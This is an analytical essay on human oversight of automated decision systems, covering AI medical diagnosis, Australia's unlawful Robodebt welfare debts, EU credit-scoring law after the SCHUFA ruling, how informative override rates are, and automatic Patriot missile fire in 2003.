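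A doctor with no new information would therefore do best to accept the system's answer in such cases nearly every time, but a doctor who does that is no longer reviewing the answers. Paying for the doctor's time makes sense only if the doctor does something else, such as looking for facts the system never had.

### What simulated cases leave out

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on MAI-DxO, explains how the test works. The researchers turned 304 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive puzzles. The doctor or the AI starts with a little information, asks questions, orders tests, and then commits to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and gives out facts when asked.

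The simulation is a much better test than a multiple-choice exam, because choosing what to ask is a large part of diagnosis. But the case file already contains whatever the original doctors found by examining the patient, while a doctor examining a real patient may miss a heart murmur. A real patient may also forget a symptom, hide how much he drinks, or describe a pain in a way that only makes sense when he points to it.

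Each of the published cases also has a known answer, usually a rare one. A high score on them doesn't show how a system would treat the far larger number of people who have a minor illness or nothing wrong, for whom an eager search for rare diseases leads to needless tests. The doctors in the comparison worked as generalists, without the specialist colleagues they would normally call about a case this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish whether patients would fare better. A hospital study is planned.

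Accuracy can also be the wrong measure. In another study published in Science, an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to list possible diagnoses as a second opinion, without making real-time decisions or managing a patient.

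In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, from You Can Know Things, an emergency doctor writes that her first aim is to find out whether a patient has something that could kill them. Her list of possible diagnoses for chest pain therefore puts heart attack above heartburn, even when heartburn is likelier. If five of 100 patients with chest pain were having a heart attack, a program that answered "heartburn" every time could be right for the other 95 and still be dangerous. Researchers can conveniently score programs against the final diagnosis, but this counts a missed heart attack and a missed case of heartburn as equal errors.

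These objections limit what the Microsoft figures prove, but they do not show that doctors diagnose better than the AI. A lead of 47 percentage points is too large to dismiss as a product of the set-up, and hospitals would be unwise to base their procedures on the hope that it will disappear in practice.

### What is left for the doctor

Examining the patient is the most useful thing a doctor can do alongside an accurate program. If the program suggests pneumonia but the doctor notices that one leg is swollen, a blood clot in the lung becomes more likely, and the doctor has a reason outside the scan to question the program's answer. A sensible rule would let doctors overturn the program's diagnosis when they can name a fact it did not have or got wrong. Doctors who disagree but can't name such a fact could order another test or ask a colleague, much as a second radiologist is brought in for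 high risk scores in MASAI.

The patient's wishes matter once there is a diagnosis. Two 84-year-old men can have the same scan and the same correct diagnosis of slow-growing prostate cancer, but one may prefer to leave it alone while the other wants it removed. A program can set out the options and the odds, but the choice depends on what each man is willing to live with, and someone has to ask him and make sure he has understood.

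Someone also has to answer for the decision. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should "complement and not supplant" doctors' decision-making, as quoted in Medical Economics. Leaving the decision with a doctor gives patients a named person to question or complain about. It is less fair to the doctor, who may be blamed for accepting a wrong answer or overturning a right one. Gaube and colleagues' warning about responsibility without power applies here because a doctor can reasonably answer for the examination, the conversation and the choice of treatment, but hardly for a software fault that no single case would reveal.

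Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share that responsibility, because they can watch results across many patients. If a program normally calls 10% of heart recordings abnormal and one week calls 30% abnormal, it has probably broken, and a hospital can see this without knowing the right answer for any one patient. The hospital can also compare the program's answers with later diagnoses and switch the program off if they increasingly disagree. In the experiment, seven of every eight participants failed to mention that the program was failing, though each had listened to all 40 recordings.

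## Australia's automated welfare debts

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a program, known as Robodebt, that demanded money back from welfare recipients. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, and produced unlawful debts for about 433,000 people. The government had less reason to stop it than a hospital has to switch off a failing diagnostic program, because Robodebt's errors looked like savings in the budget.

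The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. In her overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Holmes calls the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

### How caseworkers checked before the scheme

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, which was then part of the Department of Human Services. Employers report each worker's pay to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year.

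Before 2015, the department treated a mismatch between the two records as a reason to investigate. Each year, its staff reviewed about 20,000 files with large mismatches and strong signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to give more specific payment details. The department might raise a debt only after these checks.

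The new plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. At the old pace, staff would have needed about 43 years to review them. The department therefore automated most of the process and treated the tax figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it, so officials no longer had to establish that a debt existed. Recipients sometimes had to provide evidence of wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Anyone who failed to disprove the debt had to repay it and could also face a 10% penalty.

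Holmes doubted that there was much money left to find. A mismatch did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and staff had already reviewed the most promising files from those years.

### A debt made from an average

When a recipient did not supply details that the department accepted, the program used income averaging. It divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year.

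Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then loses her job. She earns nothing from January to June and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under the rules invented for this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year.

| January to June | What happened | What the program assumed |
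|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 |

With the penalty, the department would demand A$6,435 from someone who reported her pay correctly and owes nothing. If her employer had given exact dates, the program would have put all her pay in the first half of the year and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the tax year. Even with exact dates, averaging gives wrong results for people whose hours vary. Peter Whiteford, the commission's expert on the subject, points out in an article for Austaxpolicy that students are especially exposed to these errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

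The department wrote to people first, but in its 2015 pilots only about 40% made contact. Some letters went to old addresses. Some people who received a letter logged on and confirmed the annual total, which was correct, with no warning that the program would then spread it across the year. Staff had deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 recipients, or 76% of the people in the online system.

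### Savings that grew with the errors

The government announced the scheme as part of a package that would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from these debts. It therefore measured the scheme's success by debts raised and savings booked, and both rose when the program made mistakes.

If the department wrote to 1,000 people in the same position as the woman above and they all sent payslips, it would raise no debts. If only 400 did and the program averaged the income of the other 600, it would raise A$3.51 million in debts. These debts would appear as savings, including A$5,850 for each person whose letter went to the wrong address.

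The signal would have been more accurate if the department had subtracted debts that proved to be wrong, which would have required checking some of them. Comparing a few hundred averages with people's real payslips would probably have exposed the problem. The department could have done this when it ran a manual version in 2015 or when it released an online version to about 1,000 people in 2016. It did not properly evaluate either version before it began sending 20,000 notices a week.

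Most of Robodebt's early losses fell on recipients, so the government could go on counting the money as a gain, whereas Wiener's bottle factory would eventually have gone bankrupt on its unsold stock. Officials came to realise that the savings would fall short, partly because they had overestimated the number and size of the debts and partly because they had to hire many extra staff to handle enquiries. After refunds and other expenses, the scheme cost the government a net A$565 million, according to the Royal Commission figure cited in The Greens' *Robodebt*.

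### The warnings and who received them

Recipients who complained usually had information that the program lacked, such as whether they had a job. Complaints and appeals could therefore have provided human oversight, by showing officials what the scheme was doing to people and leading them to change it. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, also had legal advice about averaging before the scheme began.

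| Date | Warning | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house legal advice that averaging might conflict with the law | Social Services, which told Human Services; a summary reached the minister | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
| December 2016 | A letter from the Australian Council of Social Service about wrong debts and distress | The human services minister | Ministers defended the scheme |
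| While the scheme ran | Tribunal rulings that an average alone could not prove a debt | Human Services | It corrected those debts but kept the method |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Social Services | Nobody finalised it or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General's advice that an average alone could not prove a debt | The government | It stopped raising such debts in November |

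By January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of accounts of people with plainly wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but the government kept it for almost three more years.

The tribunal rulings were especially informative because an independent person had examined each case. But the department changed only the debt in question, which Argyris would have called single-loop learning. The tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings, so other recipients could not easily use them. The notices did not explain how the program had calculated the debt, and few people have the confidence to challenge a debt they can't understand, so the small number of appeals did not mean that most debts were right.

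The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have stopped the scheme in 2017. Instead, he reported that its rules reflected the law, and ministers used his report to defend the scheme. Social Services had falsely told him that Human Services changed the plan after the 2014 legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that Mark Withnell, of Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. The commission judged both to be serious corrupt conduct, but it did not refer either case to prosecutors because too little of the evidence was admissible in court.

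The scheme lasted partly because of dishonesty, but also because ministers had promised savings and senior officials knew it. Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015, had publicly described himself as a "welfare cop". Alan Tudge, who became human services minister in 2016, used information about recipients in the media in a way that discouraged criticism, and the Royal Commission called this an abuse of power. Holmes wrote that, on the evidence she had heard, welfare fraud was minuscule, but that ministers had long given the public a different impression.

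Two recipients finally forced a change by suing in the Federal Court. In the first case, brought by Madeleine Masterton, the department recalculated her debt, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The second, brought by Deanna Amato, ended in November 2019 when the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

### Refunds and settlements

Beach (2026) reports in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under the scheme, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes by taking their tax refunds or reducing their current benefits. In 2020 it announced that it would refund this money and cancel the unpaid debts.

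The first class action settlement, approved in 2021, added about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that supported a further claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026, Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

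People who repaid money they did not owe can receive a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss. Others can claim A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible for these payments can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a larger sum but could take until July 2028. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

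### Whether a caseworker would have prevented it

The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, argues that people failed by giving the machine a task beyond its abilities.

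Sun's view has some support. Under the earlier process, an officer could have asked the woman's employer when she had worked, and would have found that she owed nothing. Officers could also see that something had gone wrong. In February 2017, frontline worker Colleen Taylor emailed the head of Human Services to warn of "a very dramatic change" in how staff assessed income and calculated debts, as reported in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

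But putting a person back in the process would not have been enough. Taylor could see the problem but could not change the rule. In the manual version of 2015, staff handled the cases and still relied on the tax figure to raise a debt when nobody replied. An officer who divides A$26,000 by 26 gets the same answer as a computer. The older checks worked because officers had to look for evidence and had the power to get it from employers.

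Proper checks would also have been worth their cost if the government had counted recipients' losses. Suppose checking a debt takes an officer an hour, costs A$60 and always gives the right answer. With an average debt of about A$4,000, checking every debt is worth the cost if more than 1.5% of them are wrong. But a department that counts only its own budget loses money on the checks, because each one costs A$60 and each error found removes about A$4,000 of expected savings.

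Slower, manual work would have harmed fewer people, but debts based only on averages would have been unlawful whoever calculated them. Much of the responsibility therefore lies with the people who chose and defended the method. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He knew that the plan involved averaging and that his department had advised it would need a new law, but he did not ask why the final proposal said otherwise. Anti-corruption investigators later cleared him and three officials of corrupt conduct, which is compatible with the Commission's finding because a minister's failure to ask an obvious question is not necessarily corrupt.

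The department could have kept using computers to compare millions of tax and welfare records and pick out the ones worth investigating. But it should have treated a missing reply as missing information and passed the case to an officer, instead of raising a debt.

### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It also wanted people to have a clear way to seek review, and agencies to publish their rules so independent experts could examine them. In November 2023, the government committed to considering the framework and the auditing body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, but three years later it has introduced neither.

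Official practice is somewhat stricter. Under OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written by the office that drafts federal laws, a computer system needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision. The legislation must also name a responsible person by position, usually a minister or agency head. That person need not look at any decision, like the doctor whose name appears on Doctronic's renewals. The note is guidance for agencies and does not have the force of law.

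Recent changes in care for older and disabled people have reduced the role of human judgment. Since November 2025, an automated tool has set the level of support for older people who need help at home. Human assessors collect the information but could not override the result, even when someone's health had worsened and the tool gave that person less support. In July, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate voted to let assessors override the tool, but the bill had not passed the lower house. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the independent MP Kate Chaney complains that the government's later remedy covers only "clearly incorrect" results.

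Unlike the European Union, Australia has no general right to a human decision. In September 2026, Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, with the power to override them, and give people a right to a fast review. According to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), the bill would also create a public register of automated systems. The register would fill a gap, since only four of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so. The government is still consulting on its own framework, so it is unlikely to support the bill, which OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists as still before parliament.

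In *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, Brookes (2026) reported in October that some of the most severe automated welfare penalties were about to resume. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to follow social security policy. It says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving staff training.

Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice, has assessed the reforms made or proposed since the scheme. His *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* concludes that they protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such failures. Requiring express legal authority would probably have done more to obstruct Robodebt than letting caseworkers override the computer. Ministers would have had to ask parliament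 to change people's entitlements years afterwards, and Holmes was certain that this would have met opposition.

But Parliament can also make a poor method lawful, and the method may still give wrong answers. In August 2026, it passed a law that lets computers make decisions involving discretion or judgment in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) describes the dispute over automation surrounding the law. Before the law passed, Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned in a LinkedIn post quoted by iTnews that it would make automated decisions harder to review.

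## Credit scores and the law on automated decisions

The European Union's right to a human decision comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The rule is easy to apply when a lender's computer refuses a loan without any employee involved, but harder when one company calculates the credit score and an employee at another signs the refusal. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on which company had made the decision in such a case.

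### The SCHUFA case

In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had turned down a woman after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA groups people who share certain characteristics and predicts whether someone will repay from how others in the group behaved.

The woman, whom the court calls OQ, asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them because it considered these trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

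The CJEU wanted to avoid a situation in which nobody had to explain the score. If it had treated the lender's decision as the only one, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated it.

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that a person will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers' applications "in almost all cases" when their scores were too low. The CJEU therefore ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

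The court assessed whether the agency's calculation of the score was automated, so a bank employee's signature on the refusal does not take the score outside Article 22. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment the same way. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner said on the day of the ruling that it had wider consequences, because AI systems often prepare decisions much as credit agencies do. A program that ranks job applicants for a manager is one likely example.

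The judgment left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorises SCHUFA's scores, rather than banning credit scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how companies use a score but not how an agency produces one.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

The CJEU did not say what percentage of lending decisions must follow a score before a lender "draws strongly" on it, so a credit agency's legal position depends on how its customers use its scores. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another reads their payslips and accepts 40. A low score could count as an automated decision at the first bank but only as evidence at the second.

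Even if a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score may not be the reason. People with low scores may also have low incomes and large debts, and a careful employee who never saw the score might refuse most of them anyway. A bank could test this by giving its staff copies of old applications that differ only in the score. If staff refused 90% of the files with a low score and 15% of the same files with a high one, the score would determine the outcome in most cases. The CJEU did not need such a test because it accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding about how banks behave.

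### What Article 22 allows

The CJEU describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never objects. The exceptions allow a company to automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

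A company that relies on a contract or consent to make automated decisions must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include the same protections. If an online lender's program refuses a loan to a nurse who consented to an automated check, she can ask for an employee to review her case, but the employee may also refuse her. Article 22 sets no accuracy standard for either decision.

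Contesting a decision is difficult without knowing the reasons for it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case in which a phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check, although her score was good. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against the customer's right to know.

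### Why lenders learn little from refusals

A lender judges its decisions by whether borrowers repay, which can take years to find out and can be observed only for people who got a loan. Suppose 1,000 people apply to borrow €5,000 for three years. The lender accepts the 700 with the highest scores, and 35 of them default. It refuses the other 300, though 240 of them would have repaid. The lender eventually sees the 35 defaults, but its records would be the same if only 40 of the refused applicants would have repaid.

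The missing outcomes make a score that is too harsh much harder to correct than one that is too generous. When a score is too generous to people who have recently changed jobs, the lender will see them default and can adjust it. But a lender whose score is too harsh on people who have recently arrived in the country refuses them, so it never collects the repayments that would show the error. A new version of the score, built from the same records, may repeat the mistake.

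Lenders try to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference. The estimates rely mainly on data about accepted applicants, who may differ from refused ones in ways the records don't show. A credit agency can sometimes see whether a refused applicant repaid another lender, but only if the applicant got another loan, perhaps at an interest rate that made default more likely.

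Lending to a random sample of the refused applicants would give better evidence. Suppose a default costs the lender €3,000 and a repaid loan earns it €500. If it lends to 30 of the 300 and six default, it loses €18,000 on those six and earns €12,000 on the rest, a net loss of €6,000. The true default rate for the group could still be anywhere from about 8% to 39%, so the lender would need a larger sample to set its cut-off with any confidence.

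The same figures show that a lender with a good scoring system can turn away many people who would have repaid. The lender loses money on any group with a default rate above about 14%, so it has good reason to refuse a group with a rate of 20%. It needs more information to tell the 240 who would repay from the 60 who would not. Applicants have more at stake than the lender, since a wrong refusal costs the lender €500 in profit but may leave a care worker without the car she needs for her job.

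### Taking part and being able to intervene

Unlike Article 22, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, as Bauer summarises in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, guard against automation bias, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and shut the system down. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign this work to competent, trained people with enough authority. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, stresses that having someone present does not satisfy Article 14 unless that person is able to override the system.

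*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles a person can have by their part in causing a decision. The role is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without the person, and corrective if the process runs by itself but the person can prevent, change or override its decisions. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. On the ten-level scale of automation, they place the boundary between approval (level 5) and a timed veto (level 6).

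A bank employee who must click "confirm" before each refusal letter goes out has a constitutive role, even if she reads nothing. A supervisor who can open any file, hold the day's letters and reverse a refusal has a corrective role, even though most letters go out without her involvement. On its plain wording, Article 22 is about whether a person took part, so the employee's click might satisfy it while the supervisor's oversight might not. Article 14 is about whether a person could effectively intervene, so the supervisor's role fits it better. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run corrective arrangement may protect people more than requiring someone to approve every decision.

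The contrast is less sharp in practice, because European data protection authorities have held since 2018 that a token human role does not avoid Article 22, and the SCHUFA judgment depended on how much the score actually influenced the decision. Unlike Article 14, Article 22 also gives applicants the right to have a person review their own case. Baum and Laux count periodic reviews and limits set in advance as corrective roles too. These can improve later decisions, but they do not help applicants the bank has already refused.

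Article 14 is hard to satisfy in credit scoring because the agency knows how it calculated the score, while the bank knows the applicant. A bank employee cannot interpret a score correctly if the agency will not say what went into it. The agency's staff could spot a faulty calculation, but they would not know that an unpaid bill counted against the applicant belongs to the applicant's brother. Effective oversight would require the agency to give the bank the main reasons for each low score, and the bank to send corrections back.

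Baum and Laux also warn about giving one person both roles. An employee who has to sign refusals to keep the queue moving is part of the process she is supposed to criticise. If she learned who is risky from years of reading the agency's scores, she may also have little independent judgment to check them with. Baum and Laux suggest having someone at another level of the organisation review the overall pattern of decisions, and showing employees where their judgments differ from independent benchmarks.

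### What applies in December 2026

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | In force, not amended |
| Article 14 of the AI Act, for credit scoring | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 of the AI Act, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Britain's replacement for Article 22 | In force since February 2026 |

The AI Act's duties for credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2027. NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* confirms that the new date applies to creditworthiness assessments, along with recruitment and access to essential services. Until then, someone in the EU who is refused a loan can rely on the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions (Article 22) but not on the AI Act's human oversight requirement (Article 14).

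In November 2025 the European Commission proposed stating in Article 22 that a company can automate a decision under the article's conditions even when a person could have made it. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change. Business groups kept pressing for changes, and a June paper from the Czech industry confederation SPCR (2026) included automated decisions among its complaints about the Council's position.

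The EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations can start only after that, and the existing rules remain fully in force in the meantime.

Britain has already loosened its rules further. It kept a version of Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. British lenders can now rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data when they automate a refusal, without showing that automation is necessary for a contract or that the applicant explicitly consented. They must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, have a person intervene, and contest it. Tighter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health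 records.

The British Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. This is clearer than the EU's wording, since clicking to approve a decision without considering it plainly fails the test. But under the Act, much of the protection comes after the decision and depends on the applicant asking for it. The practical difference for loans may be small, because many EU lenders can already rely on consent or the contract exception. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

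### Green's case against oversight rules

The American scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. He surveyed 41 of them and found that they relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes without good evidence that people can. He concluded that they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). An agency can answer doubts about a program by promising that a person will check it, and can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

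The experiments on automation bias in medicine support the first part of the argument well for reviewers who see only what the program saw. The second part is harder to prove because it requires evidence that agencies adopted programs they would otherwise have rejected, and Wilson and colleagues offer none. Still, companies have an incentive to add a nominal reviewer, who costs little and may take them outside Article 22. SCHUFA similarly defended itself by pointing to the people at other companies who made the final decisions.

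Green's argument is about governments, whereas a bank's customer can try another bank. That helps less if both banks buy their scores from the same agency.

Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works, with public review before the program starts. These requirements would have been a serious obstacle for Robodebt.

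### Authority, time and information

Defenders of human review reply that it fails when organisations set it up badly. A reviewer needs the authority to reverse a decision without being punished for it. In the opinion piece *AI’s human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that the AI Act requires someone who can override a system, while workplaces penalise the person who does. She does not measure how common this is, but it could plausibly happen at a bank. If an employee approves a loan against the score and the borrower defaults, the default will appear under the employee's name, but the bank's records won't show that a customer the employee turned away would have repaid.

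Reviewers also need time. An employee who reviews 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to read a score but not to call an employer.

The strongest reply is that a reviewer can use information independent of the score, and the loan example shows how much that is worth. Suppose reviewing all 300 refused applicants costs €20 each, or €6,000 in total. A reviewer who checks payslips and corrects mistaken records approves 40 people, of whom 38 repay and two default. The lender earns €19,000 and loses €6,000 on these loans, and the €13,000 gain more than covers the cost of the review. A reviewer with only the score would pick 40 people more or less at random, of whom about 32 would repay and eight would default. The lender would then lose €8,000 on the loans, in addition to the €6,000 spent on the review.

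These replies answer Green only if the organisation shows that its reviewers have all three. Bauer points out that a regulator can see that a company appointed and trained an overseer, but that these steps are a poor guide to whether the overseer could actually step in.

### What an override rate can prove

Companies could publish how often their reviewers overrule the machine. Wilson and colleagues propose surveying people who work with AI about exactly this. The figure is easy to collect, but it mixes together three different things. If e is the share of refusals that are wrong, c the catch rate, and f the share of correct refusals that the reviewer overturns,

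override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f.

Many combinations of the three give the same rate. The invented reviewers below each handle 1,000 refusals. A refusal counts as wrong here if it rests on a factual mistake, such as attributing another person's unpaid bill to the applicant.

| Reviewer | Wrong refusals | Wrong ones overturned | Correct ones overturned | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with an average score | 50 | 40 | 10 | 5% |
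| Picks at random, with an average score | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 5% |
| Careful, with a very accurate score | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Approves almost everything, with an average score | 50 | 4 | 1 | 0.5% |

An override rate, whether 5% or 0.5%, therefore doesn't prove whether staff are really reviewing decisions. Baum and Laux make the related point that a person who watches a system and deliberately leaves a good decision alone is still doing their job. A regulator who demanded a minimum rate would only encourage staff to overturn a few easy cases each week.

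If a reviewer never overturns a refusal, that can be strong evidence of poor review when separate evidence shows that some refusals are wrong. Suppose an audit finds that 1% of refusals are wrong, and an employee has upheld 2,000 in a row. About 20 of those were probably wrong. A reviewer who caught one error in five would have about a 1% chance of missing all 20.

A bank can measure the catch rate directly by slipping test files with known mistakes into the queue, as Anthropic's research vendor did with dangerous commands. It should also include correct refusals, to count how many the reviewer overturns. The bank can also track the loans that reviewers approved against the score. Those repayments are among the few outcomes it will see for people its program wanted to refuse. If these borrowers repay as reliably as other customers, the reviewers are correcting some of the program's mistakes.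 But the reviewers chose these applicants for good reasons, so the bank learns little about the applicants whose refusals they upheld.

A lender can reasonably let a program approve small loans within fixed limits, since defaults will eventually reveal its mistakes and the lender bears much of the cost. The program can also make the first decision to refuse a loan, as long as the applicant is told the main reasons and can quickly reach someone with the authority to change the decision. That person should focus on facts the score left out. Someone more senior should decide how many refused applicants to lend to as a test, because people reviewing individual cases can't tell whether the cut-off is wrong.

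## Military targeting with AI

A ship's crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile. A missile skimming the sea at 900 metres per second would hit 30 seconds after the ship's radar detected it 27 kilometres away. If the ship has to fire at least ten seconds before impact, the crew has 20 seconds to notice the missile, identify it and decide whether to fire. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has an average of two seconds for each.

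Navies and armies let some defensive weapons fire automatically. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode and sets limits, such as which directions the weapon covers and how fast an object must be moving to count as a threat. These limits work only if they are chosen carefully before an attack. People on the loop can order the weapon to stop, but they seldom have time to prevent the first shot. The risk of a mistaken shot is usually worth taking because the whole crew could die if the weapon fires too late, and few harmless objects fly at a warship that fast. That risk is much greater when friendly aircraft are nearby.

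### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which defend troops and bases against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly jets. On 23 March one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system's criteria for such missiles were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not working, probably because of a power failure. The battery also had no direct link to its headquarters, which might have supplied a wider radar picture.

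A person approved that shot, but the crew had about a minute to decide and no information that contradicted the system. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, it would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

In the Hornet case, the operators apparently did not realise they were approving a launch. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system fired.

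A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the main fighting, compared with nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of the objects it identified as missiles would be friendly aircraft.

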